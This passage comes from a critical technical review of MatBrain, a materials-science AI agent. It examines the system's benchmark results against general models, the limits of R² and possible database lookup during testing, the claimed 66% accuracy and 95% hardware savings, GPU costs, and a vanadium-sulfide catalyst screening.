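Shi and colleagues compared MatBrain with three general models from 2025: OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. They drew seven tasks from data they had held back from Mat-R1's training. In the three test settings, a general model answered alone from what it had learned in training, called tools itself through ReAct, or took Mat-R1's place and interpreted the results that Mat-T1 collected.

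The tasks cover writing crystal files and predicting properties, some as numbers and some as categories. The table explains five of the scores.

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| CIF syntax | Whether software can read the crystal file |
| Structure similarity | How closely the crystal in the file resembles the reference structure |
| Formation energy | How closely the predicted numbers follow the Materials Project's values |
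| Energy above hull | The same |
| Fermi energy (the Fermi level) | The same |

MatBrain came first on all seven tasks. The general models scored near zero on CIF syntax and structure similarity. ReAct improved their results by 10–20% on basic tasks, and DeepSeek-R1 gained more from working with Mat-T1 than from ReAct.

### Writing crystal files

The syntax and similarity scores catch different mistakes. The altered caesium chloride file, for example, would pass a syntax check but score low on similarity.

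A near-zero syntax score probably reflects unfamiliarity with the expected layout more than a lack of knowledge about crystals. A file can fail because the model left out one required line or added a sentence of explanation. Putting an example file in the prompt would be an easy way to test how much of the gap comes from layout.

Models much smaller than GPT-5, such as the 25-million-parameter version of CrystaLLM, can learn the format if developers train them on it. *From Knowledge to Action* (2026), a report on a hackathon for materials science and chemistry, lists results for a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model that generates crystal structures. Of its structures, 92% to 96% were physically valid and 88% to 93% had plausible compositions, depending on how much randomness its developers allowed. That model could propose any crystal, which is easier than writing the file for a particular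 compound.

MatBrain's lead on syntax therefore shows that training on crystal files works, or that calling a program like CrystaLLM does, since Mat-T1 can also call such programs. CrystaLLM alone would have been a stronger baseline than GPT-5.

Similarity is a harder test. Even the larger version of CrystaLLM failed to reproduce most of the recently published structures it was tested on. MatBrain can handle known compounds more easily because Mat-T1 can download their structures from the Materials Project.

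### What the tools add

The 10–20% gain from ReAct is modest for models that had just received access to scientific software. *Verified experience improves materials prediction with large language models* (2026) reports a larger gain, comparing a language model alone with the same model using ReAct and searching a fixed collection of reference material. The last column gives the results of models built for each task.

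| Task | Language model alone | With ReAct and search | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formation energy, average error (eV per atom) | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Band gap, average error (eV) | 1.37 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Space group, accuracy | 15% | 60% | 40% |
| Starting materials for a synthesis, score from 0 to 1 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.58 |

ReAct and search cut the error in formation energy by almost two-thirds, but the specialised model was still about seven times as accurate. On numerical tasks, an agent does best when it runs a good specialised program and reports its answer unchanged. The agent beat the specialised models at identifying space groups and choosing starting materials, where general chemical knowledge or a similar example seems to help more.

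MatBrain includes several specialised programs, such as MEGNet and CHGNet. For its numerical tasks, the most informative comparison would be with a short script that looks up the compound and, if it finds nothing, runs one of these programs. The difference in accuracy would show what the two language models contribute.

Mat-T1's advantage over ReAct is easier to interpret, because Mat-T1 practised extensively with the Mat-MCP tools during training, while a general model has only their descriptions in its prompt. DeepSeek-R1 was also a fairly favourable case for Mat-T1, because DeepSeek built it mainly for reasoning, not for calling tools. GPT-5 might gain less.

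When paired with Mat-T1, DeepSeek-R1 also no longer writes the calls itself, so part of the gain may come from dividing the work rather than from Mat-T1's training.

The comparison between MatBrain and DeepSeek-R1 paired with Mat-T1 is the best evidence for Mat-R1. Both systems use Mat-T1 to run the tools, so MatBrain's lead has to come from Mat-R1, which interprets the results. Mat-R1 did better on these tasks even though DeepSeek-R1 is far larger and was its teacher model. Some of that lead may come from Mat-R1's familiarity with the style of the test questions.

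### What R-squared measures

For numerical predictions, Shi and colleagues report R-squared (R²), which compares a model's errors with the spread of the correct values:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is the correct value for compound i, ŷᵢ is the predicted value, and ȳ is the average of the correct values. Perfect predictions give an R² of 1. Predicting ȳ for every compound gives 0, and worse predictions give negative values, with no lower limit.

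MatBrain's R² was 0.97 for formation energy, 0.99 for energy above hull and 0.84 for Fermi energy. These values are high, but the size of the errors they allow depends on how widely the true values vary among the compounds tested. The table illustrates this with two invented sets of four compounds.

| Property | Correct values (eV per atom) | Error in every prediction | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formation energy | −3, −2, −1, 0 | 0.2 | 0.97 |
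| Formation energy | −3, −2, −1, 0 | 0.03 | 0.999 |
| Energy above hull | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.2 | −2.2 |
| Energy above hull | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.93 |
| Energy above hull | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.011 | 0.99 |

The formation energies in this example vary about as much as those in the Materials Project. If the test set is similar, MatBrain's 0.97 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.2 eV per atom, slightly worse than the 0.15 that MatterChat achieved without any tools.

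The same score could also come from many exact answers and a few very bad ones, since the formula squares each error. A program that copied the correct value for 97% of the compounds and gave the average for the rest would have an expected R² of 0.97, because its only errors would come from the remaining 3%, which account for about 3% of the total spread. A plot of predictions against correct values would distinguish these cases, because copied answers would lie exactly on the diagonal.

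MatBrain scored higher on energy above hull than on formation energy, which is odd because energies above hull usually lie closer together, so the same error lowers the score more. An error of 0.03 eV per atom, about CHGNet's average on unfamiliar materials, gives a score of 0.999 for formation energy in the table but 0.93 for energy above hull.

One explanation is that MatBrain often read the energy above hull directly from the Materials Project, which stores it for every compound. A more innocent explanation is that the test included a few extremely unstable compounds, which would widen the spread of values and raise R². Errors can also cancel between similar compounds, which can help more with energy above hull than with formation energy, because formation energy compares a compound with pure elements.

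Fermi energies from different programs aren't directly comparable, so MatBrain could reliably match the Materials Project's number only by looking it up or running a calculation with the same conventions. The lower score of 0.84 suggests that it often failed to do either, so it can't have copied every answer in the test.

### Where the 66% comes from

The preprint's abstract gives the 95% reduction in the hardware barrier but no figure for accuracy, stating only that MatBrain "significantly outperforms" larger general models. The 66% figure isn't in the main text either. It appeared in press reports in September, and the team may have calculated it for the journal version or the announcement.

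According to Xinhua, MatBrain improves "comprehensive prediction accuracy" by 66% over large models including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. Diao gives the figure twice in *China Science Daily*, once for materials research in general and once for long, complex tasks in creating materials. Wu (2026), in the *Southern Metropolis Daily* article *判断更准成本更低*, uses nearly the same sentences and attributes the number to the research team. The shared wording suggests that the reports are based on the same press material and don't independently confirm the figure.

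None of the three reports gives the scores behind the 66% figure, so it is unclear whether it is a relative gain or a difference in percentage points.

| Reading | General models | MatBrain |
|---|---|---|
| 66% relative gain | 50% | 83% |
| 66% relative gain | 20% | 33% |
| 66 percentage points | 20% | 86% |
| 66 percentage points | 50% | 116%, which is impossible |

The wording suggests that the 66% figure is a relative gain, not a rise in percentage points. Chinese has a separate expression for percentage points, and neither Chinese report uses it. Xinhua's English text also uses "by 66 percent". But journalists often confuse the two, and nobody can check the calculation without the underlying scores.

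Even as a relative gain, the figure could have been calculated in several ways. It can't be the average of the relative gains on all seven tasks, because the general models scored near zero on two of them. A rise from 1% to 90% is a relative gain of 8,900%, and one gain that large would push the average far above 66%. The team could instead have averaged the scores and then compared the averages. That method gives 66% in the following invented example.

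| Task | General model | MatBrain |
|---|---|---|
| CIF syntax | 0% | 95% |
| Structure similarity | 0% | 86% |
| Each of the other five | 70% | 80% |
| Average of all seven | 50% | 83% |

In this example, almost four-fifths of MatBrain's lead comes from the two crystal-file tasks. On the other five tasks, its relative gain is only 14%. A single figure for "comprehensive" accuracy would not show that difference.

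Averaging is also a problem with R², which isn't a percentage of correct answers and can be far below zero. If a general model scored −2 on one property, that result would lower its average more than two complete failures on ordinary accuracy tests. The 66% figure also depends on the comparison, which could be with the best general model or the average of all three, and with models working alone or with tools. If the models worked alone, the figure mostly measures the value of having databases and scientific programs.

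The description "long, complex tasks" also hardly fits predicting a formation energy, which takes one or two tool calls. The 66% could come from a different set of tests, or the description could be imprecise. The seven tasks support the claim that MatBrain was more accurate than its rivals, but the size of its lead remains unclear.

### Looking up the answers

The correct values in the numerical tests came from the Materials Project, which Mat-T1 can search. The preprint's main text doesn't say that the team blocked such searches during testing. MatBrain could therefore have copied the answer from a known compound's database entry.

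Copying still requires the agent to select the right entry, because a formula can match several crystals. The database also changes over time. *Scale-Dependent Input Representation and Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Materials Property Prediction* (2026) describes a public benchmark based on Materials Project data. The researchers downloaded the crystal structures again to correct inconsistencies, which reduced the formation-energy test from 10,318 materials to 10,223. An agent that always copied could therefore score slightly below 1 if the reference answers came from an older release.

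Blocking the database would not fully solve the problem. CHGNet, M3GNet and MEGNet were trained on Materials Project calculations, probably including many of the compounds in the test. These programs tend to be more accurate on compounds from their training data than on new ones. Mat-R1's training data may also have included other properties of the test compounds.

Shi and colleagues reply that they designed MatBrain to use tools to get numbers from authoritative sources and calculations instead of recalling them from memory. This is right for everyday use. A chemist who needs the formation energy of a known compound should get the DFT value stored in the database rather than the agent's own estimate.

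Language models also do badly when they recall or guess numbers. In *MOTIF* (2026), a language model predicted the band gaps of layered perovskites from their composition and structure type. Its predictions were off by 0.552 eV on average, about half the band gap of silicon. *MOTIF* attributes this to a basic weakness in numerical prediction rather than a lack of context. The test gave the model no examples and allowed it to write only a number, so it probably understates what the model could do if it could reason before answering. The result still illustrates why an agent should use calculation programs.

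The reply still leaves it unclear what the scores mean. If MatBrain copied most of its values, an R² of 0.99 shows that it reliably finds known compounds in a database. It is weak evidence of how well MatBrain predicts the stability of a compound that nobody has calculated, which is what matters in a search for new materials. For Cs₂ErAgBr₆, the unrecorded perovskite in the case studies, there was no stored band gap to check MatBrain's estimate against.

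MatBrain can search databases during the tests, which gives it an advantage over a general model working alone. A general model with ReAct or Mat-T1 can search the same databases, provided that the team gave it the same tools. Comparisons between systems with tools are therefore much fairer, though they all partly test how well a system searches.

Xu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Build Molecules in Three Dimensions?*, show how to let a model use tools without giving it access to the answers. In their benchmark, MolDraft, a model receives a drawing of a molecule and must give the position of every atom. The model can run code, view its structure and relax it with a fast quantum-chemistry program, but it works in an isolated environment without internet access or the reference structures. A separate program checks the result.

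The Shenzhen team could run a similar test with compounds missing from both the Materials Project and the training data of MatBrain's fast predictors. The researchers would calculate the correct values with VASP, using the Materials Project's settings, and keep them hidden from MatBrain. A few hundred compounds would be enough to show whether the high scores hold for new materials.

### Familiar questions

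MatBrain has a second advantage because the test questions came from the same process as the training questions. Mat-R1 had been trained on questions with similar wording and expected answers, while GPT-5 had to infer from the prompt how to present its answer.

*Mat-Pref* (2026) gives an idea of how much familiarity can matter. It used reinforcement learning to train a model to reason about inorganic compounds, rewarding answers that software could check. It then tested the model on three kinds of question: those like the training questions, those about unfamiliar families of materials, and those about band gaps after training only on formation energies. On the band-gap questions, the trained model scored 60.0%, compared with 53.3% for Qwen3-235B-Instruct, a much larger general model. Random guessing would have scored 23.4%.

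The trained model still beat the best general model on a property it hadn't been trained on, so some of what it learned carried over. But its lead was smaller there than on the other two kinds of question. MatBrain's lead might shrink in the same way on questions from another source, or on a property absent from its training data.

Chance is a smaller concern. If the 2,000 held-out questions were split equally among the seven tasks, each task would have about 286, and a measured accuracy of 80% would have a margin of error of roughly five percentage points. That is far too small to explain the gap between a score near zero and a good one, but it could matter for close results, such as a narrow lead over DeepSeek-R1 with Mat-T1.

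A public benchmark would help with both familiarity and sample size. The one used in *Scale-Dependent Input Representation* has fixed sets of about 126,000 materials for training and 10,000 for testing, so other researchers can repeat the comparison exactly. The test would still need to prevent the agent from looking up the answers, because they are in the Materials Project too.

### Newer general models

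GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 were reasonable comparisons when the team ran its tests, but their developers have since replaced them with much stronger models. MatBrain's lead over the 2025 models is therefore a poor guide to how it compares with the models a laboratory could use now.

MolDraft gives the best recent evidence on how well models build three-dimensional molecular structures. Xu and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 300 molecules. Each model built between 25% and 76% of the molecules correctly, and only 29 molecules were built correctly by all nine. Every model did worse on molecules that contain metals, by 18 percentage points on average, and success fell sharply above about 80 atoms.

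A molecule has no repeating cell or space group, so these results don't transfer directly to crystals, but they do suggest that the near-zero scores from 2025 are out of date. A model that can place every atom of a complicated metal compound, using code and checking its own work, should be able to produce a readable CIF, if only by having Pymatgen write the file. The best model still failed on about a quarter of the molecules, so Shi and colleagues' criticism of weak geometric reasoning still partly holds.

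Newer models can also take on open-ended materials research. In Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench*, models search for new materials that conduct heat well but not electricity, for use between stacked computer chips. All seven models tested found some by calculation. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 4.0 per run, Claude Opus 5 averaged 3.4, and GPT-5.6 Luna, in last place, averaged 1.3. Only GPT-5.6 Sol found one with a plausible way to make it. None of these models was specially trained as a materials agent, and the work resembles the long research tasks for which the press reports praise MatBrain.

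A general model can improve the prediction programs that an agent like MatBrain depends on. In *Optimizing Expert-Designed Crystal Graph Networks for Band-Gap Prediction*, Zhang and Yakobson (2026) gave a general coding agent a standard benchmark with more than 100,000 crystals. The agent built a network on its own that predicted band gaps more accurately than all 17 expert-designed models reported for the task that weren't trained on outside data. It combined known methods, such as giving the network information about each pair of neighbouring elements and about the crystal's space group.

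MatBrain was designed to call MEGNet to predict a band gap, but an agent of this kind could first write a better predictor. Writing one takes far more computation than a single tool call, but a laboratory would need to do it only once. The laboratory could add the predictor to Mat-MCP, where Mat-T1 could use it like any other tool.

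## The claim of 95% lower hardware cost

The 95% figure compares the prices of two purchases. Shi and colleagues put a cluster of H100s, Nvidia's data-centre processors, at about $600,000. They put a workstation that can run MatBrain at about $15,000. It contains two RTX 4090s, graphics cards that Nvidia designed mainly for gaming. The saving is

1 − 15,000 / 600,000 = 97.5%

which the preprint rounds down to "over 95%".

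The cluster is presumably for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, because it is the only one of the three rival models that a laboratory can download. Xinhua mentions GPT-5 in the same sentence as the cost saving, but OpenAI sells access to GPT-5 without releasing the model, so there is no hardware price to compare.

The $600,000 figure is plausible. DeepSeek released most of R1 in a format that uses 8 bits, or one byte, per parameter, so the model takes up about 671 gigabytes (GB). A standard server with eight 80 GB H100s has 640 GB of memory, which is slightly too little, so a laboratory would need two servers at roughly $300,000 each. If the laboratory compressed DeepSeek-R1 to 4 bits per parameter, the model would fit on one server, and the saving would be 95% instead of 97.5%.

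### Fitting two models into 48 gigabytes

Each RTX 4090 has 24 GB of memory, so the workstation has 48 GB. The table shows how much the two models need at different levels of precision.

| Bits per parameter | Mat-R1 | Mat-T1 | Both | Left over from 48 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 61 GB | 28 GB | 89 GB | None |
| 8 | 30.5 GB | 14 GB | 44.5 GB | 3.5 GB |
| 4 | 15.3 GB | 7 GB | 22.3 GB | 25.7 GB |

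Shi and colleagues trained Mat-R1 with 16-bit numbers. At that precision, Mat-R1 doesn't fit on the workstation even by itself, because all of its experts have to be in memory.

The models also need memory for the text they are working on. For every token, a model's attention layers store two lists of numbers, called keys and values, so that they don't have to recompute them. At 16 bits per number, the memory needed in bytes is

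2 × 2 × layers × heads × 128 × tokens

The first 2 counts keys and values, and the second is the number of bytes per stored number. Each head stores 128 numbers for a token's key and 128 for its value. Qwen3-14B, the basis of Mat-T1, has 40 layers with eight heads each, while Mat-R1's base model has 48 layers with four each. Storing the keys and values for 19,000 tokens, the average length that Mat-T1 reached in training, takes 3.1 GB for Mat-T1 and 1.9 GB for Mat-R1.

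That brings the total at 8 bits to 49.5 GB, just over the limit. The workstation could still run MatBrain in several ways:

- With both models at 4 bits, each fits on its own card with plenty of room for text.
- With Mat-R1 at 4 bits and Mat-T1 at 8 bits, the total is about 34 GB.
- With both at 8 bits, the computer could load them in turn. Six rounds would take up to 12 loads of perhaps five to ten seconds each, which is tolerable for one user but awkward for several.

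The team doesn't state in the preprint's main text which precision it used for the workstation. SuperMap's *System Requirements*, written for an assistant built into mapping software, recommends more generous hardware, with at least 48 GB for Qwen3-14B alone, and gives two RTX 4090s as an example.

### What compression costs in accuracy

This kind of compression, called quantisation, rounds each parameter to one of a limited number of values. Four bits allow 16 values. If a group of parameters lies between −0.8 and 0.7, the values could be 0.1 apart, so 0.34 would become 0.3. Eight bits allow 256 values, about 0.006 apart over the same range, so the rounding error would be at most 0.003.

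At 8 bits, models usually score almost as well as they did before compression. At 4 bits, they typically lose up to a few percentage points, and sometimes more on long chains of reasoning, where an early mistake affects every later step. The loss also depends on the compression method. Good methods reduce it by keeping the most sensitive parameters at higher precision.

MatBrain may be more sensitive than a chatbot because its work involves exact numbers and strict formats. The software would reject a misspelt tool name, but a changed digit in a crystal file could go unnoticed.

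The main text also doesn't give the precision the team used in its accuracy tests. If the team tested MatBrain at 16 bits on data-centre processors, the accuracy results and the $15,000 price apply to different versions of the system. Running the 2,000 held-out questions again on the workstation would show how accurate the workstation version is, and would take little effort compared with training the models.

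### The price in late 2026

The RTX 4090 cost $1,599 when Nvidia launched it in 2022. An undated listing by the price tracker BestValueGPU gives about $2,755 for a new card and $2,199 for a used one. Two new cards at $2,755 each would leave about $9,500 of the $15,000 for the rest of the workstation.

Graphics card prices have since risen sharply. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) reports a 35% increase in three months across the cards it tracks. Yicai Global's *Prices of High-End Consumer Discrete Graphics Cards at Shenzhen Huaqiangbei Market* (2026) describes a rapid rise in Shenzhen, MatBrain's home city, and attributes it to the construction of AI data centres.

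The RTX 5090, the 4090's successor, launched at $1,999. By September 2026, the cheapest US listings were above $5,000, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's RTX 5090 cards are ending up in AI servers in bulk* (2026). Ferreira (2026) reports in *Canadian scalper places 40+ Nvidia RTX 5090s on Facebook Marketplace* that in November a reseller in Canada was asking more than $6,600 each for over 40 of the cards, which was still below one Canadian shop's price.

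Two RTX 5090s at $6,600 each, with the same $9,500 for everything else, would bring the workstation to $22,700. The saving would still be 96%, and would fall below 95% only if the workstation cost more than $30,000. The buyer would also get more memory, because the two cards have 64 GB, enough to hold both models at 8 bits and the text they are processing.

Data-centre hardware has also become more expensive, at least in China, where US export bans restrict supply. Mujtaba (2026), in *China Fails To Stop Tech Firms From Using NVIDIA Chips*, reports that banned systems with Nvidia's newer Blackwell processors reached $1.1 million on the black market, about twice their original price.

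### What the figure leaves out

The 95% figure covers only the computers that run the language models. MatBrain also needs computers for its scientific tools, which the team ran on a separate cluster. Some of these tools, such as MatterGen and CHGNet, work best on graphics processors, and the two language models may already fill most of the workstation's memory.

The fast programs don't necessarily need much hardware. Shibayama and Nakamoto (2026, *Mat3ra adds support for NVIDIA ALCHEMI*) report that one H100 relaxed 4,000 crystal structures in about three minutes when Nvidia's new software processed hundreds at a time. Relaxing them one at a time, the usual method, took close to three hours. Both authors work for Nvidia, so this is a vendor's own benchmark, but even at the slower rate, one H100 would relax 10,000 structures in under eight hours. Mat3ra also rents out this kind of computing,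 so a laboratory wouldn't have to buy the processor.

DFT is a much bigger expense. If a calculation took two hours on one machine, 10,000 of them would take more than two years. A laboratory that wants to check more than a few candidates with VASP therefore needs its own computing cluster or time on a shared one. It also has to pay for a VASP licence.

An agent built on DeepSeek-R1 would have the same tool costs if it used the same tools. These costs don't change the saving in dollars, but they make it a smaller share of the total. If the tools cost $100,000 in either case, MatBrain would cost $115,000 and the DeepSeek-R1 agent $700,000, a saving of 84%.

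The figure also leaves out training, for which the team used a server with eight H800s, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. A laboratory that only uses the finished models doesn't pay for this. But one that wants to retrain Mat-R1 on its own results, or train Mat-T1 to use new programs, would need similar hardware during training.

Shi and colleagues also say that MatBrain lowers running costs. For electricity, this is very likely true for a single user, since two RTX 4090s draw up to 900 watts and 16 H100s can draw about 11,000. However, a cluster can answer many people at once. At the team's prices, it costs the same per user as the workstation if it serves 40 times as many people. The 95% reduction therefore applies to the minimum a laboratory must spend to run a model itself, which the preprint calls the "hardware deployment barrier", and not to the cost of each answer.

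### Paying per use

Most laboratories that use a large model pay a company to run it, based on the amount of text processed, instead of buying a cluster. The price of this has fallen fast. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. They estimated that this cost falls about 13-fold a year.

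Their most relevant example is the science benchmark GPQA Diamond. In January 2025, scoring 75% with OpenAI's o3-mini cost about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 per question.

Earlier estimates of how fast the price of a given level of performance falls vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites annual falls of about 3-fold on one mathematics benchmark and 24-fold on another, and a range of 10-fold to 1,000-fold for the price of text. Roodman and Bye estimate that the fall slows from 75-fold a year when a level of performance is first reached to 4.7-fold a year two years later. They warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what people actually pay.

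A materials task costs more than a GPQA question because an agent reads long tool results over several rounds. The table shows how many tasks a laboratory would have to run per working day for a $15,000 workstation to be cheaper over four years. The prices per task are invented, and the calculation ignores electricity and maintenance.

| Price per task at the start | Break-even if the price stays the same | Break-even if it falls 4.7-fold a year |
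|---|---|---|
| $0.04 | 375 tasks a day | About 1,200 tasks a day |
| $0.40 | 38 tasks a day | About 120 tasks a day |
| $4.00 | 4 tasks a day | About 12 tasks a day |

The last column is higher because, with prices falling at that rate, four years of steady use cost only about 1.27 times as much as the first year. For a group that asks a few dozen routine questions a week, paying per use is almost certainly cheaper. The comparison is less clear for a group that always wants the newest model, because it would keep paying high launch prices.

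None of these prices is for materials research. The GPQA example shows what a certain level of scientific knowledge costs, but a model at that level might still use the team's tools less well than MatBrain. A laboratory could also combine the two approaches by running Mat-T1 on its own computer and paying a company for the analysis. At 4 bits, Mat-T1 would need only one graphics card.

### Running another open model

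A laboratory could also use the same workstation for a newer general model. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card are at most about a year behind the strongest models on several benchmarks. If that still holds, a laboratory buying a workstation in late 2026 can run a free general model about as strong as the best ones of late 2025. DeepSeek-R1 dates from January 2025, so matching its general ability no longer requires a $600,000 cluster.

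This makes DeepSeek-R1 a poor baseline for a purchase in late 2026. The saving also comes entirely from the models' size. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which the team turned into Mat-R1, would save just as much without further training, and a single model would need less memory than a pair. To offer more for the same money, MatBrain therefore has to do better at materials research than a current open model of similar size. Shi and colleagues compared it only with much larger general models.

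### Who gains from running MatBrain locally

A local system is most economical for heavy, steady use. A group that screens materials every day can run a workstation through nights and weekends, and each additional task costs little more than the electricity. The group also controls when its models change, whereas a company can update or withdraw a hosted model in the middle of a project. This control makes it easier to repeat earlier work.

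Some laboratories can't use a hosted model at any price. Their computers may be cut off from the internet for security, or the company that runs the model may not offer it in their country. Others have unpublished compounds or manufacturing data that they don't want to send to an outside company. For example, Diao describes how the Chinese chemical producer Xingfa Group combined MatBrain with its own data.

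Running the models locally doesn't by itself keep a project confidential. Mat-T1 can search the web through Bing and look up compounds in the Materials Project, and a series of such queries could reveal what a laboratory is working on. To prevent this, the laboratory would have to turn off web search and keep its own copies of the databases.

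## The search for a nitrogen-fixation catalyst

The largest project in the preprint is a search for a catalyst that turns nitrogen gas into ammonia. It is also the only example that Shi and colleagues report taking into the laboratory. Industry makes ammonia, mostly for fertiliser, by combining nitrogen and hydrogen at several hundred degrees and over 100 times atmospheric pressure. Many chemists would like to make it at room temperature with water and electricity instead:

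N₂ + 6H⁺ + 6e⁻ → 2NH₃

This is hard because the two atoms in a nitrogen molecule hold together very strongly. In water, the electrons and hydrogen ions (H⁺) combine much more easily to make hydrogen gas.

### From an enzyme to vanadium sulfides

Some bacteria make ammonia at ordinary temperatures with an enzyme called nitrogenase. The most common form contains a cluster of iron, sulfur and molybdenum atoms, and a rarer form has vanadium in place of the molybdenum.

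MatBrain's search started from this enzyme. Mat-T1 retrieved information about the metal clusters, and Mat-R1 combined this with what it had learned in training. MatBrain concluded that chemists had used vanadium less than molybdenum in artificial catalysts. It proposed compounds of vanadium, sulfur and either iron, cobalt or nickel. The researchers then assigned MatBrain to explore these compounds. The preprint calls this stage "interactive", so people may also have steered the earlier discussion.

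The idea is reasonable but not especially original. Chemists have tried other vanadium compounds for the same reaction. *V2O3/VN electrocatalysts with coherent heterogeneous interfaces for selecting low-energy nitrogen reduction pathways*, for example, describes a catalyst that combines vanadium oxide and vanadium nitride. Molybdenum may also be the better choice, since the molybdenum enzyme uses roughly a quarter of its electrons to make hydrogen and the vanadium enzyme uses about half. A fair test would compare a vanadium sulfide with its molybdenum counterpart under the same conditions, but the preprint's main text doesn't report one.

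### Seven filters

Mat-T1 called MatterGen to generate 30,000 structures across the three sets of elements. Seven filters then reduced them to 38.

| Filter | Who or what made the decision | Structures left |
|---|---|---|
| Contains only vanadium, sulfur and one of the three other metals | MatBrain had proposed the elements | About 27,000 |
| Plausible electric charges on the atoms | Mat-T1 applied chemical rules | 21,954 |
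| No duplicates | Mat-R1 chose the tolerances | Not reported |
| No overlapping atoms | Not reported | 10,128 |
| At most 0.025 eV per atom above the hull | Mat-R1 chose the limit, and the phase-diagram tool calculated the energies | 42 |
| Band gap below 2.0 eV | Mat-R1 chose the limit, and MEGNet estimated the gaps | 42 |
| Absent from existing databases | Not reported | 38 |

Shi and colleagues say that MatBrain carried out the whole screening autonomously, but they do not say who chose the seven filters or their order. This matters for assessing its autonomy, because running a sequence that a person planned takes much less judgement than planning it.

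The charge filter relies on the rule that the charges in a crystal must add up to zero. Sulfur in such compounds usually has a charge of −2. In V₂Fe₆S₄, one of the rejected formulas, the four sulfur atoms total −8, so the eight metal atoms would average only +1 each, which is unusually low for vanadium and iron. In CoV₄S₈, which the team later made, the eight sulfur atoms total −16. If cobalt is +2, the four vanadium atoms average +3.5, which is plausible because vanadium commonly forms both +3 and +4 ions.

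Removing duplicates requires tolerances for how much two structures can differ and still count as the same. Mat-R1 set these at 0.3 for atomic positions, 0.2 for cell lengths and 5 degrees for angles. These are the default settings of Pymatgen's structure matcher, although the preprint calls them optimised. They are reasonable, but choosing them required no knowledge of these sulfides.

None of the seven filters tests whether a material would be a good catalyst. A catalyst for this reaction has to hold nitrogen firmly enough for the first hydrogen atom to attach, but loosely enough to release the ammonia at the end. Researchers usually estimate this by calculating how strongly nitrogen and the intermediate molecules stick to the crystal's surface. Mat-MCP includes FairChem, a collection with models for this kind of calculation. The main text doesn't mention using FairChem this way, so the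 case for catalytic activity rested almost entirely on the comparison with the enzyme.

### A stability limit smaller than the error

The stability filter removed the most structures, about 99.6% of those that reached it. Its limit of 25 meV per atom is strict, a quarter of what MatterGen's developers allowed. The battery material Li₂ZrCl₆, at 28 meV per atom, would have failed even though chemists have made it.

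The limit is also smaller than CHGNet's average error of 30 meV on unfamiliar materials, so the phase-diagram tool can't reliably distinguish a compound at 20 meV from one at 50 meV.

The error matters more when a search starts with thousands of poor candidates. If CHGNet's errors follow a bell curve with an average size of 30 meV, a compound that is really 100 meV above the hull would appear to be within the limit about 2.3% of the time. If 1,000 of the 10,128 candidates were at that height, about 23 would pass by chance, more than half of the 42 that passed in total. With errors of this size, the filter would also wrongly reject about a quarter of compounds exactly on the hull.

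The 1,000 is an invented number, and the real share of candidates that passed only because of errors could be smaller. Some errors may cancel, and many candidates may have been too unstable for any plausible error to let them pass. But newly generated structures may resemble CHGNet's training data less than the materials in its developers' test did, which would make the errors larger.

The main text reports no DFT calculations for this search, though running them on the 42 remaining candidates would have been an obvious next step. At two hours each, they would take 84 hours on one machine, and Mat-MCP already includes VASP.

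### A band-gap filter that removed nothing

All 42 stable candidates passed the band-gap filter. Shi and colleagues report that MEGNet estimated all of them to be semiconductors with gaps below 2.0 eV, the range Mat-R1 had identified as best for passing electrons to nitrogen.

Experiments on similar compounds make the first part of this doubtful. In *Synthesis, Crystal Structure and Physical Properties of FeV4S8 and KFe2V8S16*, Sui, Zhang and colleagues found that FeV₄S₈, which has iron where the team's compound has cobalt, conducts like a metal at room temperature and becomes an insulator only below 163 kelvin (−110 °C). They list four vanadium sulfides with no other metal (VS, V₃S₄, V₅S₈ and VS₂) that are also metallic. In *Structural, magnetic, and electronic properties of vanadium-substituted nickel chromium sulfide*, Vaqueiro, Bold and colleagues replaced chromium with vanadium in a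 related nickel compound. The compound was a semiconductor when it contained little vanadium and a metal once vanadium filled about 30% of the positions it shares with chromium.

Many of the 42 could therefore be metals. MEGNet predicts the band gap as a continuous value, so it can easily return a small positive gap for a material that has none. This error would not have harmed the search, because metals also conduct well and would have passed a filter with only an upper limit on the gap. But such a filter was unlikely to remove many vanadium sulfides, since it accepts both metals and narrow-gap semiconductors.

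### What 48 hours and 100-fold measure

Shi and colleagues report that generating and screening the structures took 48 hours, about 100 times faster than traditional work by human experts. They don't describe how they measured the traditional time, beyond saying that such research takes months. A hundred times 48 hours is 4,800 hours, which is 200 days of round-the-clock work, or more than two years of work for one person at 40 hours a week.

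Whether either figure is fair depends on which tools the expert is allowed to use. A materials scientist with MatterGen, CHGNet and Pymatgen would screen the 30,000 structures with a script that runs unattended, not by hand, which would take far longer than two years. The calculations would take as long as MatBrain's did on the same computers. Even at the slower speed in Nvidia's test, one H100 could relax the structures in under eight hours.

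MatBrain mainly saves the time needed to write and debug that script, which might take someone who knows the programs a few days and a newcomer several weeks. That saving is valuable for newcomers, and the preprint is right that MatBrain makes this work easier for non-specialists. For experienced researchers, a speed-up of two to five times seems more likely than 100. A simple, direct test would be to give several researchers the same task, programs and hardware, and time them.

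The 48 hours also cover only the computer search, not making the material or measuring its performance, which take most of the time in many catalyst projects. People made the choice that connected the hypothesis to the experimental validation, although Xinhua describes the model as completing the full chain from one to the other.

### Choosing and making CoV₄S₈

A researcher picked CoV₄S₈ from the shortlist because it contains four vanadium atoms for each cobalt atom and appeared to be stable. The main text doesn't include the compound's calculated energy above the hull or a comparison with the other 37 candidates.

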